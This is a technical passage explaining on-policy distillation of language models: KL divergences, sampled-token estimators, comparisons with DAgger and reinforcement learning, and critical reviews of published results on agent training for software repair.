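$$\text{forward KL}=\sum_a \pi_E(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi_E(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)},\qquad \text{reverse KL}=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_E(a\mid s)}.$$

Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices and is the same quantity as $\ell(s)$. Reverse KL averages over the student's. Suppose that only three tokens are possible:

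| Token | Student | Teacher | Term in forward KL | Term in reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.220 | 0.659 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.593 | −0.254 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms) | | | 0.373 | 0.405 |

Training changes the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. A step on forward KL moves each logit in proportion to $\pi_E-\pi_\theta$, which is −0.4 for A, +0.4 for B and 0 for C. For reverse KL, the corresponding values are −0.416, +0.376 and +0.040. The two updates are similar here because the student already assigns every token a reasonable probability.

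Forward and reverse KL differ when the student gives low probability to a token that the teacher prefers. Suppose the student assigns two tokens probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, while the teacher assigns them 0.1 and 0.9. The forward KL gradient pushes the second token's logit up by 0.899, and the reverse KL gradient pushes it up by only 0.009, about a hundred times less. Reverse KL is therefore poor at introducing tokens that the student almost never generates, so Thinking Machines first trained its student on recorded answers.

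Forward and reverse KL also lead to different compromises when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher gives 49% each to two good tokens and 2% to a bad one. One student picks the first good token 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. Another picks each good token 33% of the time and the bad one 34% of the time. Forward KL is lower for the second student (0.33 against 1.58), because the first rarely picks a token that the teacher picks often. Reverse KL is slightly lower for the first student (0.63 against 0.70), because it rarely picks the token that the teacher avoids.

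### One sampled token in place of the whole vocabulary

Either sum runs over the whole vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000 tokens. Many systems use only the one token that the student actually wrote. To see why this works, differentiate the reverse KL:

$$\nabla\sum_a \pi_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_E}=\sum_a(\nabla\pi_\theta)\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_E}+\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta .$$

Probabilities always add up to 1, so the last sum is zero. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the rest is an average over tokens drawn from the student:

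$$-\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big],\qquad r(a)=\log\frac{\pi_E(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)} .$$

The student drew one such token when it wrote its answer, so that token gives an estimate that is correct on average. Training treats the score $r$ as a fixed number and raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly. In the table's example, A scores −1.099, B scores +0.847 and C scores 0. The average over the student's choices is −0.405, which is the negative of the reverse KL.

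A single token's score can be extreme. If the student picks a token that it gave a probability of 1% and the teacher gave one in a million, the score is −9.2. A low score also doesn't identify a better token, as Song and Zheng point out. If the student wrote A and it scored low, the update raises B's logit three times as much as C's, because the student gave B three times C's probability. The teacher gave B seven times C's probability, but the score doesn't include that information.

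The countdown shows the same problem. After "9 8 7 5", the student with the lookup table guesses among nine digits. If it writes 2 and the teacher gives 4 a probability of 99%, the 2 gets a score of about −4.5 and the other eight digits gain probability equally. Training favours the right digit only when the student writes 4.

### Differences from DAgger and from reinforcement learning

| | DAgger | On-policy distillation | Reinforcement learning with one reward per answer |
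|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the text | Student, sometimes mixed with the expert | Student | Student |
| Feedback | The expert's action at each prefix | The teacher's probabilities at each prefix | One number for the whole answer |
| Effect of an update | Copies the expert's action | Moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's | Makes tokens from better answers more likely |
| Earlier data | Kept | Usually discarded | Usually discarded |
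| Requirement | An expert who can name the next action | Access to the teacher's probabilities, normally over the same vocabulary | A way to grade answers |

With forward KL over the full vocabulary, on-policy distillation is very close to DAgger. The differences are that the label is a set of probabilities instead of a single token, and each update uses only new data. The sampled version of reverse KL differs more, because the teacher scores the student's token instead of supplying its own. A person who can only name the next token could label data for DAgger but couldn't provide these scores.

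DAgger's guarantee doesn't depend on retraining on old data, so in principle the old data can be discarded. But training on fresh text isn't always better. Song and Zheng describe Semi-OPD, a method that keeps a fixed set of student answers and teacher scores and recalculates only the student's probabilities. It beat training on new answers in most of their math tests.

The contrast with reinforcement learning is larger, because a teacher's scores vary from token to token and are available even when every answer fails. Suppose a student answers a maths problem four times and only one answer is right. A simple version of reinforcement learning scores each answer by its reward minus the group's average. Every token of the right answer gets +0.75 and every token of the wrong ones gets −0.25, even if a wrong answer's only error is one sign among 1,000 tokens. If all four answers are wrong, every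 score is zero and the student learns nothing.

The teacher's scores are also available before an answer ends, so training can use short or unfinished answers. But unlike a grader's scores, which reward success, they reward resemblance to the teacher, so a student that finds a better method than its teacher's may get low scores for it.

### ImitKD, MiniLLM and GKD

Early distillation of text generators was behaviour cloning. In sequence-level distillation, which Kim and Rush proposed in 2016, the teacher generates complete texts and the student trains on them. Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues applied DAgger's idea to distillation in 2020. Their method, ImitKD, trained small models for translation and summarisation on a mixture of prefixes from reference texts and prefixes generated by the student, with the teacher's predictions as labels.

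Two methods from 2023 applied the idea to larger language models: MiniLLM, by Gu and colleagues, and GKD, by Agarwal and colleagues. Song and Zheng explain how they differ. GKD treats each prefix as given and matches the next token there. Its user chooses the share of student-written text and the kind of divergence. MiniLLM minimises the reverse KL over whole texts, so a token's score also includes the scores of everything that comes after it:

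$$R_t=r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots+r_T .$$

An invented example shows why this can matter. A teacher writes half its letters with a formal greeting and half with a casual one, and its sign-off matches the greeting 99% of the time. The student is too simple to base its sign-off on the greeting. Training that treats each position separately pulls the student's greetings towards an even split. An even split is then also the best compromise for the sign-off, so half the letters mix the two styles. Over whole letters, this student's reverse KL is 1.61, compared with 0.68 for a student that writes almost only formal letters. MiniLLM's scores can lead to the second solution, because a mismatched sign-off also lowers the score of the greeting before it.

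But summing later scores adds a lot of noise. To counter this, MiniLLM samples from a mix of the teacher and the student, as DAgger does with its mixing rate, and corrects for length. Without these measures, its student quickly learned to write short, repetitive or meaningless answers while the reverse KL kept falling. Thinking Machines found no practical benefit from including later tokens' scores, so it scores each token on its own.

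### Qwen3 and a replication

The result that drew most attention to the method came from the 2025 technical report on Qwen3, Alibaba's family of models. Thinking Machines quotes its figures for a student with 8 billion parameters. After training on recorded teacher answers, the student scored 55.0% on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems. From that starting point, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the student scored 55.6% at the start, 61.3% after reinforcement learning and 63.3% after distillation.

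Thinking Machines then tried to repeat the result. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 recorded reasoning answers, which brought the model to 60% on AIME'24. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using about 77,000 prompts, raised the score to 70%. The company extrapolated from the earlier part of the run and estimated that reaching 70% with recorded answers alone would have taken about 2 million prompts. By that estimate, distillation uses 9 times less compute if the recorded answers already exist, and 30 times less if the teacher still has to write them.

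The baseline in that comparison is a projection, and the saving covers only the last ten points. Adding the compute for the first 400,000 answers to both sides reduces the advantage to about 3.4 and 4.4 times. The calculation also assumes a teacher with 32 billion parameters. The experiment used one with 8 billion because it performed slightly better, so the actual compute was somewhat lower.

Behaviour cloning can also take a student of this size well above 70%. Thinking Machines notes that DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which learned from a stronger teacher's recorded answers, scored 86% on the same test. The number of prompts used to reach that score is not public, so the result can't be used to judge efficiency.

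In a second experiment, to compare the speed of the two methods more directly, the company trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning and then used it to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. Distillation also used shorter answers and smaller batches, so it needed 50 to 100 times less compute overall. In another test, the student trained on a single maths problem for 20 steps of 256 answers each and still came close to the teacher's AIME'24 score. Even one prompt can therefore supply plenty of varied prefixes, at least when teacher and student share a base model.

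It is less certain how much of such gains comes from the teacher's judgement. Song and Zheng describe an experiment by Ding and Zhang (2026) that trained only on the least probable fifth of the student's tokens and matched ordinary on-policy distillation. Giving all those tokens the same fixed penalty, with no teacher, worked about as well. In that set-up, training helped mostly by making the student stop picking its own improbable tokens, which resembles sampling at a lower temperature. The finding applies to the version that scores one sampled token and may not hold when the teacher supplies all its probabilities.

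### The cost of the teacher

The large savings above count only the last stage of training, not the compute used to produce the teacher. That is reasonable if a suitable teacher already exists. Song and Zheng point out that Qwen3's 1,800 GPU hours exclude building the stronger teacher. In the second experiment by Thinking Machines, the reinforcement learning run produced the teacher, so the full procedure took slightly more compute than reinforcement learning alone.

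Song and Zheng report a comparison by Wu and colleagues (2026), in which merging several specialists by on-policy distillation took less than a fifth of the compute of reinforcement learning in each domain. With the compute for training the specialists included, the total was 1.14 to 1.19 times that of reinforcement learning.

Reusing the teacher for several students can make up for this. Suppose that training a small student by reinforcement learning takes 1 unit of compute, training a large teacher takes 4, and distilling the teacher into a student takes 0.1. Four students then take 4.4 units with the teacher and 4 without. With five or more students, using the teacher takes less compute overall.

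In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a comparison at equal compute was much less favourable. Gu and colleagues gave MiniLLM and ordinary next-token training the same amount of compute, counting what the teacher used during training. MiniLLM therefore made fewer updates, and its average score on later tasks was lower at all three student sizes. Training on a teacher's scores can use compute more efficiently than reinforcement learning but less efficiently than training on more ordinary text.

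### Merging specialists in 2026

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (January 2026) describes a three-stage procedure that several other developers also use in some form. First, ordinary fine-tuning produces a general model. Next, separate training runs, mostly reinforcement learning, turn copies of it into specialists in areas such as maths, coding and web search. Finally, the general model writes answers in every area and the relevant specialist scores them.

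The table shows Xiaomi's results on the seven benchmarks where a specialist was better than the student.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (maths) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
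| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

On the first six benchmarks, the student closed at least seven eighths of the gap to the teacher, and on five of them it scored slightly higher than the teacher. Xiaomi's default loss adds a reward for correct results to the teachers' scores, which may explain why the student overtook the teachers. On BrowseComp, the student closed less than a third of the gap. On five other benchmarks, no specialist beat the student, so it served as its own teacher, and its scores changed by between −3.9 points (creative writing) and +4.1 points (difficult chat prompts). The claim in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in all domains is therefore too strong.

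The BrowseComp teacher was the only one of the seven trained by ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. *Train4Merge* (2026) similarly found, in three domains, that students learned more from teachers trained by reinforcement learning. It suggests that reinforcement learning keeps a teacher closer to the model it shares with the student, which makes the teacher easier to imitate.

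Later reports describe similar stages with different losses. They include *GLM-5* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026), *Micius-Flash* (2026) and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Report | Teachers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Specialists and the student itself | Reverse KL from the sampled token, plus a reward for the result |
| *GLM-5* | Final versions from earlier training stages | Reverse KL from the sampled token |
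| *DeepSeek-V4* | More than ten specialists | Reverse KL over the full vocabulary |
| *Motif 3* | Seven specialists | Reverse KL from the sampled token, with task rewards switched off |
| *Micius-Flash* | Four specialists | Forward KL over the teacher's 32 most probable tokens and one category for the rest |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | One specialist for agent tasks and one for safe, helpful conversation | Reverse KL over the full vocabulary |

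DeepSeek replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation. It rejected the single-token estimate because it was noisy and often made training unstable. Storing more than 100,000 numbers per position for every teacher would be impractical, so the system stores the teacher's last internal state, a much shorter list of numbers, and recalculates the probabilities from it when needed. It also sorts the training data by teacher, so a processor needs to hold only one teacher's final layer in memory at a time.

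GLM-5's developers trained it in several successive stages of reinforcement learning, and later stages eroded skills from earlier ones. To recover those skills, they used this method in a final stage, with earlier versions of the model as teachers on the prompts from the earlier stages.

Thinking Machines measured this kind of repair on a small scale. Training Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B on ordinary chat prompts then brought instruction-following back up to 83%, and the company-knowledge score rose to 41%. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes a preventive version in Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5, where one of the teachers is a frozen copy of the student that keeps the student from drifting.

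If the specialists share a base model, this last round of training may not be necessary at all. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) merges them one layer at a time. Suppose that specialist $i$ has the weight matrix $W_i$ in some linear layer, and that $C_i$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the layer's inputs $x$. The single matrix that best reproduces all the specialists' outputs, by squared error, is

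$$W=\Big(\sum_i W_iC_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i C_i\Big)^{-1}.$$

With one weight per layer, specialist weights of 2 and 4, and average squared inputs of 1 and 3, the merged weight is $(2\cdot1+4\cdot3)/(1+3)=3.5$. The method only requires running each specialist on a few hundred of its own answers, and the merged model was more accurate on average than either specialist. Because those answers come from the specialists, which act as teachers, rather than from the merged student, the method's success suggests that exposure bias is a minor concern when all the models are closely related. The method does not work for a teacher of a different size or architecture.

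### The same model with extra information as teacher

On-policy self-distillation uses a copy of the student as the teacher, so it needs no stronger model. The copy receives extra information in its prompt and scores the answers that the student wrote without that information. Song and Zheng compare several versions, which differ in what the teacher receives. OPSD gives it a worked solution, SDFT gives it an expert's demonstration, and SDPO gives it feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message from a failed program. OPCD gives it lessons from earlier attempts or a set of instructions that the student should learn to follow without seeing them.

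Such an expert is no more capable than the student and differs only in what it has read. A solution to a maths problem follows from the problem itself, so the student could in principle work out whatever the teacher knows. When the extra information doesn't follow from the prompt, the same difficulty arises as with the technician who knew which server had failed.

Suppose the teacher's input identifies which of two servers failed, but the student's does not. The teacher gives 90% to restarting the failed server, 1% to restarting the other and 9% to checking the log. With forward KL, the student's best policy is the plain average of the teacher's distributions in the two cases, which gives 45.5% to each restart and 9% to the log. With reverse KL, the best policy is the geometric average, rescaled to add up to 1, which gives 34% to each restart and 32% to the log. Reverse KL gives the log more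 probability than forward KL does because the teacher gives the log 9% in both cases, but gives each restart only 1% in one of them. If the teacher gave the log only 0.1%, the student would check it less than 1% of the time under either loss.

The expert may also change during training, which DAgger's theory does not allow for. In SDFT's experiments, a frozen teacher was stable but weak, and a teacher that always matched the current student was unstable. A moving average of the student's recent parameters worked best. But in OPCD's experiments on a puzzle game and medical questions, a frozen teacher did better than a continuously updated one.

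A self-teacher helps only if the model can use the extra information. Models trained on new science material with SDFT generally learned it better, and retained older skills better, than with ordinary fine-tuning. The smallest model in the comparison, however, did worse with SDFT.

Extra information in the teacher's prompt can help for reasons other than revealing the answer. Ichihara and colleagues (2026) replaced the solution in the prompt with a worked example from an unrelated maths problem, and the student often improved more than it did with the matching solution. Trivial examples did not work, so the content of the prompt still mattered. Each condition had only one training run. If the result holds up, the worked example mainly changes how the teacher reasons, and the student learns that way of reasoning rather than the answer.

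## Correcting agents that act over many turns

A language model acting as an agent writes in turns. Each turn usually contains some reasoning and a tool call, such as a web search or a command that edits a file. Software runs the call and adds the result to the prompt before the model writes its next turn. If a step is a whole turn, $T$ is the number of turns and the expert's label is a complete turn. *ATOD* (2026) argues that turns are a more natural unit than tokens for guiding an agent, because the agent commits to an action through a complete turn and the environment responds only between turns.

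An agent's mistake can change more than the text. If an agent overwrites the wrong file, the file stays damaged in every later turn. To return to an earlier state, researchers need a saved copy of the files as well as the text. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) adds that the same command can have different consequences in different states. But the environment's replies also help expose mistakes. If the student leaves out a required argument, the tool returns an error message, and the teacher can respond with a corrected call. The survey warns that the teacher's feedback can become less reliable as tool errors accumulate.

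In on-policy distillation, the student's tool calls run before the teacher has seen them. *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the teacher check each turn in full before the software runs its tool call. This keeps bad calls out of the environment, but it also gives the student less practice at dealing with their results.

### When a weak student gets nowhere

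A student that writes every turn itself may never reach a state where the teacher's advice is useful. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a cold-start problem. Before training, the paper's smaller student submitted a patch in 52% of software-repair tasks and solved 11%. If such a student spends 40 turns in the wrong part of a codebase, the teacher can comment on all 40 without showing how to edit the right file or test a fix. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because a group of attempts that all fail gives it nothing to reward.

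The usual solution is to start with behaviour cloning, as Thinking Machines did before its on-policy distillation. Another solution is to let the teacher write some of the turns, so that the agent gets further in early trajectories (complete records of its turns and the environment's replies).

### Three ways to share the turns

The simplest arrangement switches from the student to the expert once. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the student starts a software-repair task, and the expert takes over at a random point in the first 30 turns and finishes it. The expert receives the student's history rewritten in the expert's format, with nothing to indicate that another model wrote it.

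In one example, a program for checking configuration files ignored a setting when the user supplied a list instead of a single string. The student spent 29 turns looking for the cause, mostly viewing the same three files in sections of 50 lines. The expert then read the rest of one file, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, and fixed it. The trajectory therefore contains an example of what to do after 29 wasted turns, which a recording of the expert alone would lack.

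Lauffer and colleagues keep a trajectory only if the final patch passes the tests, and they train only on the expert's turns. They chose this design partly because plain DAgger never carries out the expert's label for a student's turn, so there is no final result by which to judge the label. However, only the first expert turn follows a history written entirely by the student. Later ones follow a growing number of expert turns, and DAgger's guarantee no longer applies.

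Li and colleagues apply DAgger's random mixing to whole turns, and the teacher labels every turn. They set the mixing rate $\beta$ to 1 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the remaining three. They also tested a trajectory-level version, in which the student writes up to 40 turns and the teacher completes the task. They call this version AggreVaTe-style, but it shares only the handover with Ross and Bagnell's AggreVaTe. The student still copies the teacher's turns instead of learning from estimated costs.

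In SCoRe, the method from Lyu, Wang and colleagues' *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2026), the teacher intervenes much less. The student attempts the whole task. If it fails, the teacher reads the attempt and replaces the earliest incorrect step, and the student continues from there. The teacher may repeat this up to five times, and the trajectory becomes training data if the student succeeds.

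One example is a geometry problem in which $BA=AD=DC$, the point $D$ lies on $BC$, and angle $ACD$ is 22.5°. The task is to find angle $ABC$. The student wrongly calculated angle $CAD$ as 135°. The teacher replaced that turn with one that gave 22.5°, and the student went on to the correct answer, 45°.

Unlike the other two designs, SCoRe removes the mistake from the history. In the countdown example, the teacher would replace the 5 in "9 8 7 5" with a 6, and the student would continue from "9 8 7 6". SCoRe's corrections therefore teach a student to avoid its typical mistakes, but they don't show it how to recover from them. Returning to an earlier step is easy after a calculation or a search, which changes nothing outside the text, but an agent that edits files would need its files restored too.

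### SCoRe's objections to plain DAgger

Lyu and colleagues give two reasons why plain DAgger is unsuitable for agents. The first is that many turns can be judged right or wrong only later, when a tool returns a result or the task succeeds or fails, but DAgger collects the teacher's action at each state without waiting for the outcome.

DAgger, however, requires only the action the teacher would take in the same state, not a judgment of the student's turn. Any competent agent has to choose that action without hindsight. Hindsight can produce better labels, but it can also bring in information that the student could not have had. In SCoRe, for example, the teacher sees the correct answer while it looks for the mistake.

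In another of the paper's examples, the student had to name the award that the performer of "Smoke on the Water" earned. It found that members of Deep Purple had received an Ivor Novello Award and gave that as its answer. The expected answer was the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame, and the teacher's correction was to search for that. The student then gave the expected answer, which counted as proof that the correction was sound. But the question gives no reason to prefer one honour over the other. This is the same problem as with the technician who knew which server had failed.

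The second, stronger objection is that DAgger relies on a teacher that may be wrong, while SCoRe discards corrections that don't lead to success. The teacher in Li's experiments solved only 684 of 2,338 training tasks (about 29%). Its labels still went into training as long as the trajectory ended in a valid submission, whether or not the patch worked. Sriraman's results suggest that training can average out a teacher's varied mistakes, but the student will learn a mistake that the teacher makes consistently.

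Lyu and colleagues also claim that SCoRe reduces the growth of errors from $T^2\varepsilon$ to $T\varepsilon$. Their proof assumes that the student's error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ in the states it reaches by itself. Their result is the earlier bound $uT\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ with $u=1$, so it assumes the low error that training is supposed to achieve. They describe the result as conditional, not as a guarantee for real agents.

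### Which turns the student should copy

Training on the student's own turns can undo the benefit of training on the expert's turns. Lauffer and colleagues started with a 32-billion-parameter student that solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests for each solution. Training on the expert's turns in 961 shared trajectories and on 2,000 full expert trajectories raised this to 40.0%. When they also trained on the student's turns in the shared trajectories, the score was 31.8%. Those turns include the mistakes that the expert had to repair. With a 7-billion-parameter student, also training on the student's turns made no difference.

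SCoRe does train on turns the student wrote, apparently without harm. This may be because its corrected trajectories contain no turn that the teacher identified as the cause of failure.

Passing the tests doesn't ensure that a trajectory is worth copying, either. Some tasks were so easy that an agent could solve them despite getting stuck in a loop. Lauffer and colleagues therefore removed trajectories with three identical actions in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. Without this filter, the score of the larger student fell from 40.0% to 36.4%. (Their own example of the configuration checker would fail the second test, because the student views files more than 20 times in a row.)

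The comparison with behaviour cloning is encouraging but uncertain. Training on about 3,000 full expert trajectories gave 36.0%, against 40.0% for the mixture of nearly the same size. The difference is 20 tasks, or about 1.3 standard errors if the two results are independent. The evidence for Lauffer and colleagues' conclusion that later handovers help more is very weak. Handovers in turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 led to scores of 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%, and the highest and lowest scores differ by eight tasks.

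In SCoRe, reinforcement learning raised the student's scores more than training on corrections did. On eight maths and factual benchmarks, a student with 7 billion parameters averaged 43.0 after behaviour cloning and 46.1 after training on corrected trajectories. It reached 52.3 after a further stage of reinforcement learning, which started each attempt just before an earlier mistake and gave a partial reward for reproducing the teacher's correction. The 72-billion-parameter teacher averaged 51.1. On four harder search benchmarks, a different student averaged 25.4 after training on corrections and 24.2 after on-policy distillation, although the distillation used a different teacher.

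### Turn-level mixing in software repair

Li and colleagues trained two students from the Qwen3 family, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, a 30-billion-parameter model. They trained the students on tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software issues with tests, and held back 100 of its tasks for evaluation. They also tested the students on 466 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, because the other 34 would not run in their setup. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

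| Training method | 4B, SWE-Gym holdout | 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 8B, SWE-Gym holdout | 8B, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on 293 tasks | 8.0 | 11.6 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| Supervised training on teacher trajectories | 15.0 | 22.9 | 12.0 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 16.0 | 23.4 | 16.0 | 26.2 |
| Trajectory-level mixing | 16.0 | 24.5 | 17.0 | 27.3 |
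| Turn-level mixing | 17.0 | 27.3 | 19.0 | 29.8 |

Turn-level mixing ranks first in every column, but on the SWE-Gym holdout its lead over on-policy distillation is one task for the smaller student and three for the larger. On SWE-bench Verified, the smaller student solved about 127 tasks after mixing and 109 after distillation. If the runs are independent, this gap of 3.9 points is about 1.4 standard errors, and the larger student's gap of 3.6 points is about 1.2.

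The agents attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would be more precise. If the results for the smaller student differed on only 80 tasks, a net gain of 18 would be about two standard errors. That calculation still ignores variation between training runs. The paper gives one score per method and no spread across runs, and Block and colleagues found that neighbouring versions of the same model can differ sharply in long rollouts.

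### Unequal baselines and a high mixing rate

The supervised baseline had much less data. Li and colleagues trained it on only the 684 successful teacher trajectories, while mixing used five batches of 512 trajectories, minus those without a valid submission. Some of mixing's advantage over supervised training may therefore come from having more trajectories, regardless of which model generated them.

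On-policy distillation used batches of the same size but had to start with the untrained student. Turn-level mixing starts with $\beta=1$, so its first round is behaviour cloning. A fairer test would give distillation the same first round. The unequal start matters most for the cold-start claim, which is based on results early in training. After about 3,000 training samples, the 4B student solved 20 of 100 SWE-bench tasks with mixing and 13 with distillation. Distillation may do much better once the student can work as an agent, as in Xiaomi's software-repair results.

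Li's method also follows DAgger only loosely. Each round trains only on a new batch instead of adding it to the old ones. That alone need not invalidate DAgger's guarantee, which also covers other no-regret methods. The mixing rate is a bigger departure. At $\beta=0.6$, the chance that the student writes the first ten turns alone is about one in 10,000, but after training it has to write all of them. The mixing penalty in the guarantee also never shrinks if $\beta$ stays at 0.6, so the theorem gives no guarantee here.

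Trajectory-level mixing, in which the student writes up to 40 turns in a row, scored 2.5 to 2.8 points lower on SWE-bench Verified than turn-level mixing. It should have scored higher if the main benefit were practice in the student's own states. The gaps could be chance, but they don't support the idea that turn-level mixing does better because it shows the student more of its own mistakes.

### Divergence curves and failure types

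To look for exposure bias more directly, Li and colleagues measured how far the 4B student's token probabilities were from the teacher's on histories the student wrote itself. They used the reverse KL divergence, averaged over one attempt at each of 100 SWE-Gym tasks. With supervised training, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126. With either kind of mixing, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. With on-policy distillation, it was still near 0.126 after 3,000 samples.

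Li and colleagues attribute the rise in divergence under supervised training to the student reaching states its data didn't cover. Overfitting to 684 trajectories could produce the same curve. Measuring divergence on new histories written by the teacher would help distinguish the two explanations, because only overfitting should increase it there, but the paper doesn't report that measurement. The curves also don't show whether the divergence grows from turn to turn.

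Lauffer and colleagues measured change over turns using numerical representations of each agent's history. The distance between student and expert histories dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then continued to grow. Different sets of expert histories stayed close to each other, so longer histories alone don't explain the growth. But the distance doesn't show that the student performs worse in its own histories than in the expert's, since two competent programmers can also take different routes through a codebase.

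Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 assign one main cause to each failed attempt by the 4B student. Converting their percentages to task counts gives these approximate numbers.

| Training method | Solved | Wrong solution | Wrong file | Syntax or runtime error | Nothing submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 142 | 40 | 13 | 223 |
| Reinforcement learning | 54 | 141 | 49 | 5 | 217 |
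| Supervised training | 107 | 194 | 83 | 71 | 11 |
| On-policy distillation | 109 | 221 | 67 | 62 | 7 |
| Trajectory-level mixing | 114 | 225 | 53 | 61 | 13 |
| Turn-level mixing | 127 | 212 | 65 | 52 | 10 |

(The first row adds up to slightly more than 466 because the published shares exceed 100%.)

The largest change is in the last column, because all four methods that use the teacher taught the student to submit a patch. Turn-level mixing had ten fewer syntax or runtime errors and nine fewer wrong solutions than distillation. Of the four methods, trajectory-level mixing led to the fewest edits to the wrong file, perhaps because the teacher's long continuations show how to find the right one. The untrained student and the one trained by reinforcement learning made fewer still, but they submitted only about half as many patches.

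The paper also divides the attempts without a submission into types. It reports that after distillation, 44.3% of them were repetitive loops, and after turn-level mixing, 57.5% ran out of context. These should be shares of only about seven and ten attempts, respectively. Some of the published figures are impossible with so few attempts. Supervised training left about 11 attempts without a submission, so one attempt would be about 9%, yet the table lists 0.5% and 1.1% for two of the types. The claim that context length is now the main bottleneck therefore has little support.

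### A faulty benchmark and a distant frontier

SWE-bench Verified has known defects. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's report, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

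These faults probably have little effect on the differences between Li's methods, which start from the same students and are scored on the same tests. Stronger models often failed the audited problems, so small students would probably fail most of them anyway. Comparisons between model families are less reliable. Li and colleagues point out that their 8B student beat SWE-Gym-32B, which scored 20.6%, but the two systems have different base models, which may have seen different amounts of the benchmark.

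A score of 29.8% is also far below those of the best systems in 2026, such as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which had reached 73.4% in January. A student that often edits the wrong file can learn a lot from watching a competent teacher take over. It is uncertain whether the same method would help an agent whose remaining failures are mostly subtle.

### Student histories and teacher-written turns

No independent team appears to have repeated Li's software-repair comparison. The closest test so far is Gao, Zou and Marttinen's *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026), which separates two choices that Li's comparison changes together: who writes the earlier turns, and who writes the tokens of the current turn while the teacher's probabilities serve as labels. In on-policy distillation, the student writes both. In DAgger with whole-turn labels, the student may write the earlier turns, but the teacher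 writes the current turn for the student to copy.

Gao and colleagues tested all four combinations with three models in four environments, including a simulated household and an online shop. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student with advice on how to do the task in its prompt. The table shows the success rates for Qwen3-8B.

| Earlier turns | Current turn | Question answering with tools | Office tasks | Household | Shop |
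|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Teacher | 81.7% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| Student | Teacher | 81.1% | 74.8% | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| Teacher | Student | 79.8% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 69.1% |
| Student | Student | 74.5% | 65.9% | 60.8% | 58.9% |

Student histories with teacher-written turns had the highest success rate in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and environment, and full on-policy distillation had the lowest in all 12. When the teacher wrote the current turn, using student histories instead of teacher histories added about 2 points on average. With student histories, having the teacher write the current turn added about 8 points. Much of the advantage of DAgger-style labels over distillation may therefore come from letting the teacher write a whole turn, which also fits Li's results.

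A bad start to a turn restricts how the teacher can finish it. When Qwen3-8B's teacher wrote a complete turn after a student's mistake, its action was appropriate 80.2% of the time. When it had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of the student's tool call, the rate fell to 56.2%.

The smaller benefit from student histories seems to come from learning to recover. Between 83% and 85% of the student histories contained an uncorrected mistake, compared with 14% to 19% of the teacher histories. Gao and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B students from all four groups the same flawed histories to continue. The students trained on student histories with teacher-written turns corrected the most mistakes and completed the most tasks.

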